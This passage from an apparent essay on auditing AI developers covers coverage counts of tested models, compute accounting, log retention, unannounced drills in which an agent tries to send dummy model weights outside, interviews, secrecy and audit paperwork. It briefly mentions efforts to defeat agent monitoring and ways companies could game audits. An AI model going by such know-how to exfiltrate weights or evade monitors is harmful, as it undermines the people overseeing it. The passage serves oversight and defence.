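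The company may object that six of the nine missing models were slight variants of models it had tested. Excluding only those six would make coverage 31/34, or about 91%. The company may have a point, since retesting every small variant could waste the testers' time. But if it can settle the definition after seeing the count, it can improve its score without testing anything, which is policy weakening on a small scale. The auditor should report the figure under the agreed definition and mention the objection.

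A company could also reach 100% coverage by running a ten-minute test on everything. The auditor should therefore repeat some of the tests at full effort, as AAL-2 requires, and check the computing logs to see how long the original tests ran.

To find drift, the auditor has to repeat the count using the same definitions. Suppose the logs showed 20 qualifying models the year before and the register listed 19. Coverage has then fallen from 95% to 77.5% (31 of 40), although the reports on file look as good as ever. The testers fell behind even though they tested more models in the second year, so they need more people or faster tests. A new form on which managers confirm that each model has been tested would probably change nothing.

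The logs belong to the company, so this audit can't rule out fraud. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which tracks what all of a company's computing power was used for. If the company had 100 units of computing and the logs account for 97, a hidden training run could have used at most three. That rules out a large secret model but not a modified copy of an existing one. Compute accounting is technically difficult, and they expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing largely on trust.

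A developer may also delete logs without meaning to hide anything. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative audit finding in which a company's routine deletion rules had removed data that investigators later needed. If a developer kept its deployment logs for 90 days, an auditor who came once a year would see logs for only about a quarter of the year. The auditor's contract should therefore set how long the developer must keep its logs.

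### Drills and interviews

An auditor could use an unannounced drill to test what happens when a model misbehaves, which even a high coverage figure doesn't measure. With the consent of one or two senior people, the auditor could have a harmless agent try to send a dummy file, labelled as model weights, to an outside address at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The auditor would then time how long it takes for an alert to appear, for a person to respond and for someone to stop the agent. This would be an easy way to check OpenAI's promise of an alert within 30 minutes.

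Unlike a ship's crew, the staff on duty at an AI company would not know that the drill was a drill, so the auditor would see what they normally do. A real incident might begin during the drill, and staff who expect drills may dismiss a real alarm. Holding only a few drills a year, with somebody on hand who can call them off, would limit both risks.

Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option for embedded evaluators, while Brundage and colleagues mention regular unannounced inspections only at AAL-4. A drill seems to need few enough resources to belong at AAL-2. Testing live systems has already revealed previously unknown vulnerabilities. In March 2026, one METR employee found several while spending three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's agent monitoring.

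Confidential interviews can explain what the logs show. The auditor should pick the interviewees from a full staff list, including people who have recently left, because a company that nominates them will probably choose its most enthusiastic staff. The auditor should ask specific questions, such as "What happened the last time a test was not finished by the release date?", because the answers can be checked against the logs. A general question like "Do you follow the testing procedure?" makes it easy to just say yes. If the auditor asks the same questions each year, the answers can also show whether practice is changing.

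Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers. For this to happen, the company has to make clear that confidentiality agreements allow it. A manager could easily guess who said what in a team of four, so the auditor should combine answers from several teams.

The same paper suggests bonuses for compliance and penalties for non-compliance to reduce self-censorship. But in shipping, bonuses and zero targets encouraged crews to hide injuries and edit rest logs. An AI company that paid its testing team for a clean audit would probably get one even if the team had found problems.

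### Secrecy, cost and scarce expertise

Developers worry, with reason, that auditors will leak their secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though that figure covers all third parties, not just auditors. The count in the worked example requires only model names, dates, fingerprints and computing totals, and nobody could rebuild a model from those. But a competitor could learn from them how many models the company trains and how quickly, so the auditor might have to read the lists on the company's premises, on a monitored computer that can't copy or export anything.

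Repeating the tests requires more access. Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could bargain over access, so a company that refuses access to a model's internals might offer more queries or computing power instead. But in their results, internal access was hard to replace when the developer might be substituting answers.

A company that refuses access should also face consequences. Charnock and colleagues would require it to give the evaluator a specific reason, and Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if the reason is inadequate. Without such a rule, the company can keep the auditor away from the records that matter.

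Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. For the smallest company that the Illinois law covers, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would be 0.2% of revenue, and a deeper audit at $5 million a year would be 1%. Staff time and delayed releases may well cost more than the fee. In an illustrative plan by Gomez and colleagues, auditing just two sets of model safeguards and the response to incidents takes 280 days of work, more than one person's working year. That could be too much for a small developer. Auditing one or two important commitments would then make more sense than a shallow audit of them all.

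The shortage of experts is more serious. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on compliance work but low on AI expertise, and the specialist evaluators the reverse, so they suggest the two work together.

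Different parts of the audit also need people with different skills. Someone who compares 40 models in the logs with 31 in a register has to understand the company's computers well enough to notice a missing log, but doesn't need to know virology. The few people who know virology could concentrate on repeating the tests. Many of them have worked for AI companies and own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on narrow technical tasks, but would not let anyone lead the audit of a company whose shares they hold.

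### Keeping the audit from adding paperwork

The evidence from shipping most strongly supports the objection that audits create paperwork. If a company's framework had 20 objectives with five controls each, and the company had to document every control each quarter, it would produce 400 records a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn audits into "procedural box-ticking", and Gomez and colleagues warn that overly frequent audits cause "assurance fatigue". On a ship, the crew has to fill in the forms, and their complaints put some limit on how many there are. If AI fills in the forms, nobody may complain, and the number of forms could grow much faster.

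Auditors can avoid some of this paperwork by using records that already exist. If the deployment log shows when staff first used a model, nobody needs to sign a statement about it. Auditors should also not close a finding just because the company has written a new procedure. In the worked example, they would close it when a later count showed that coverage had risen.

Companies also need a rule for retiring useless documents. Every document could have an owner and expire after a year unless the owner shows that the law requires it, that somebody used it to make a decision during the year, or that people need it in an emergency. Emergency plans need an exception because a good one may go unused for years, and a drill can show whether it still works. Someone who does the work a document describes should have a say in whether it is kept.

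Giving each procedure an expiry date reverses the usual incentive to keep everything, because a manager would have to justify keeping a procedure instead of deleting it. The developer should still store expired versions where auditors can read them, because it could otherwise let an inconvenient commitment expire without anyone noticing.
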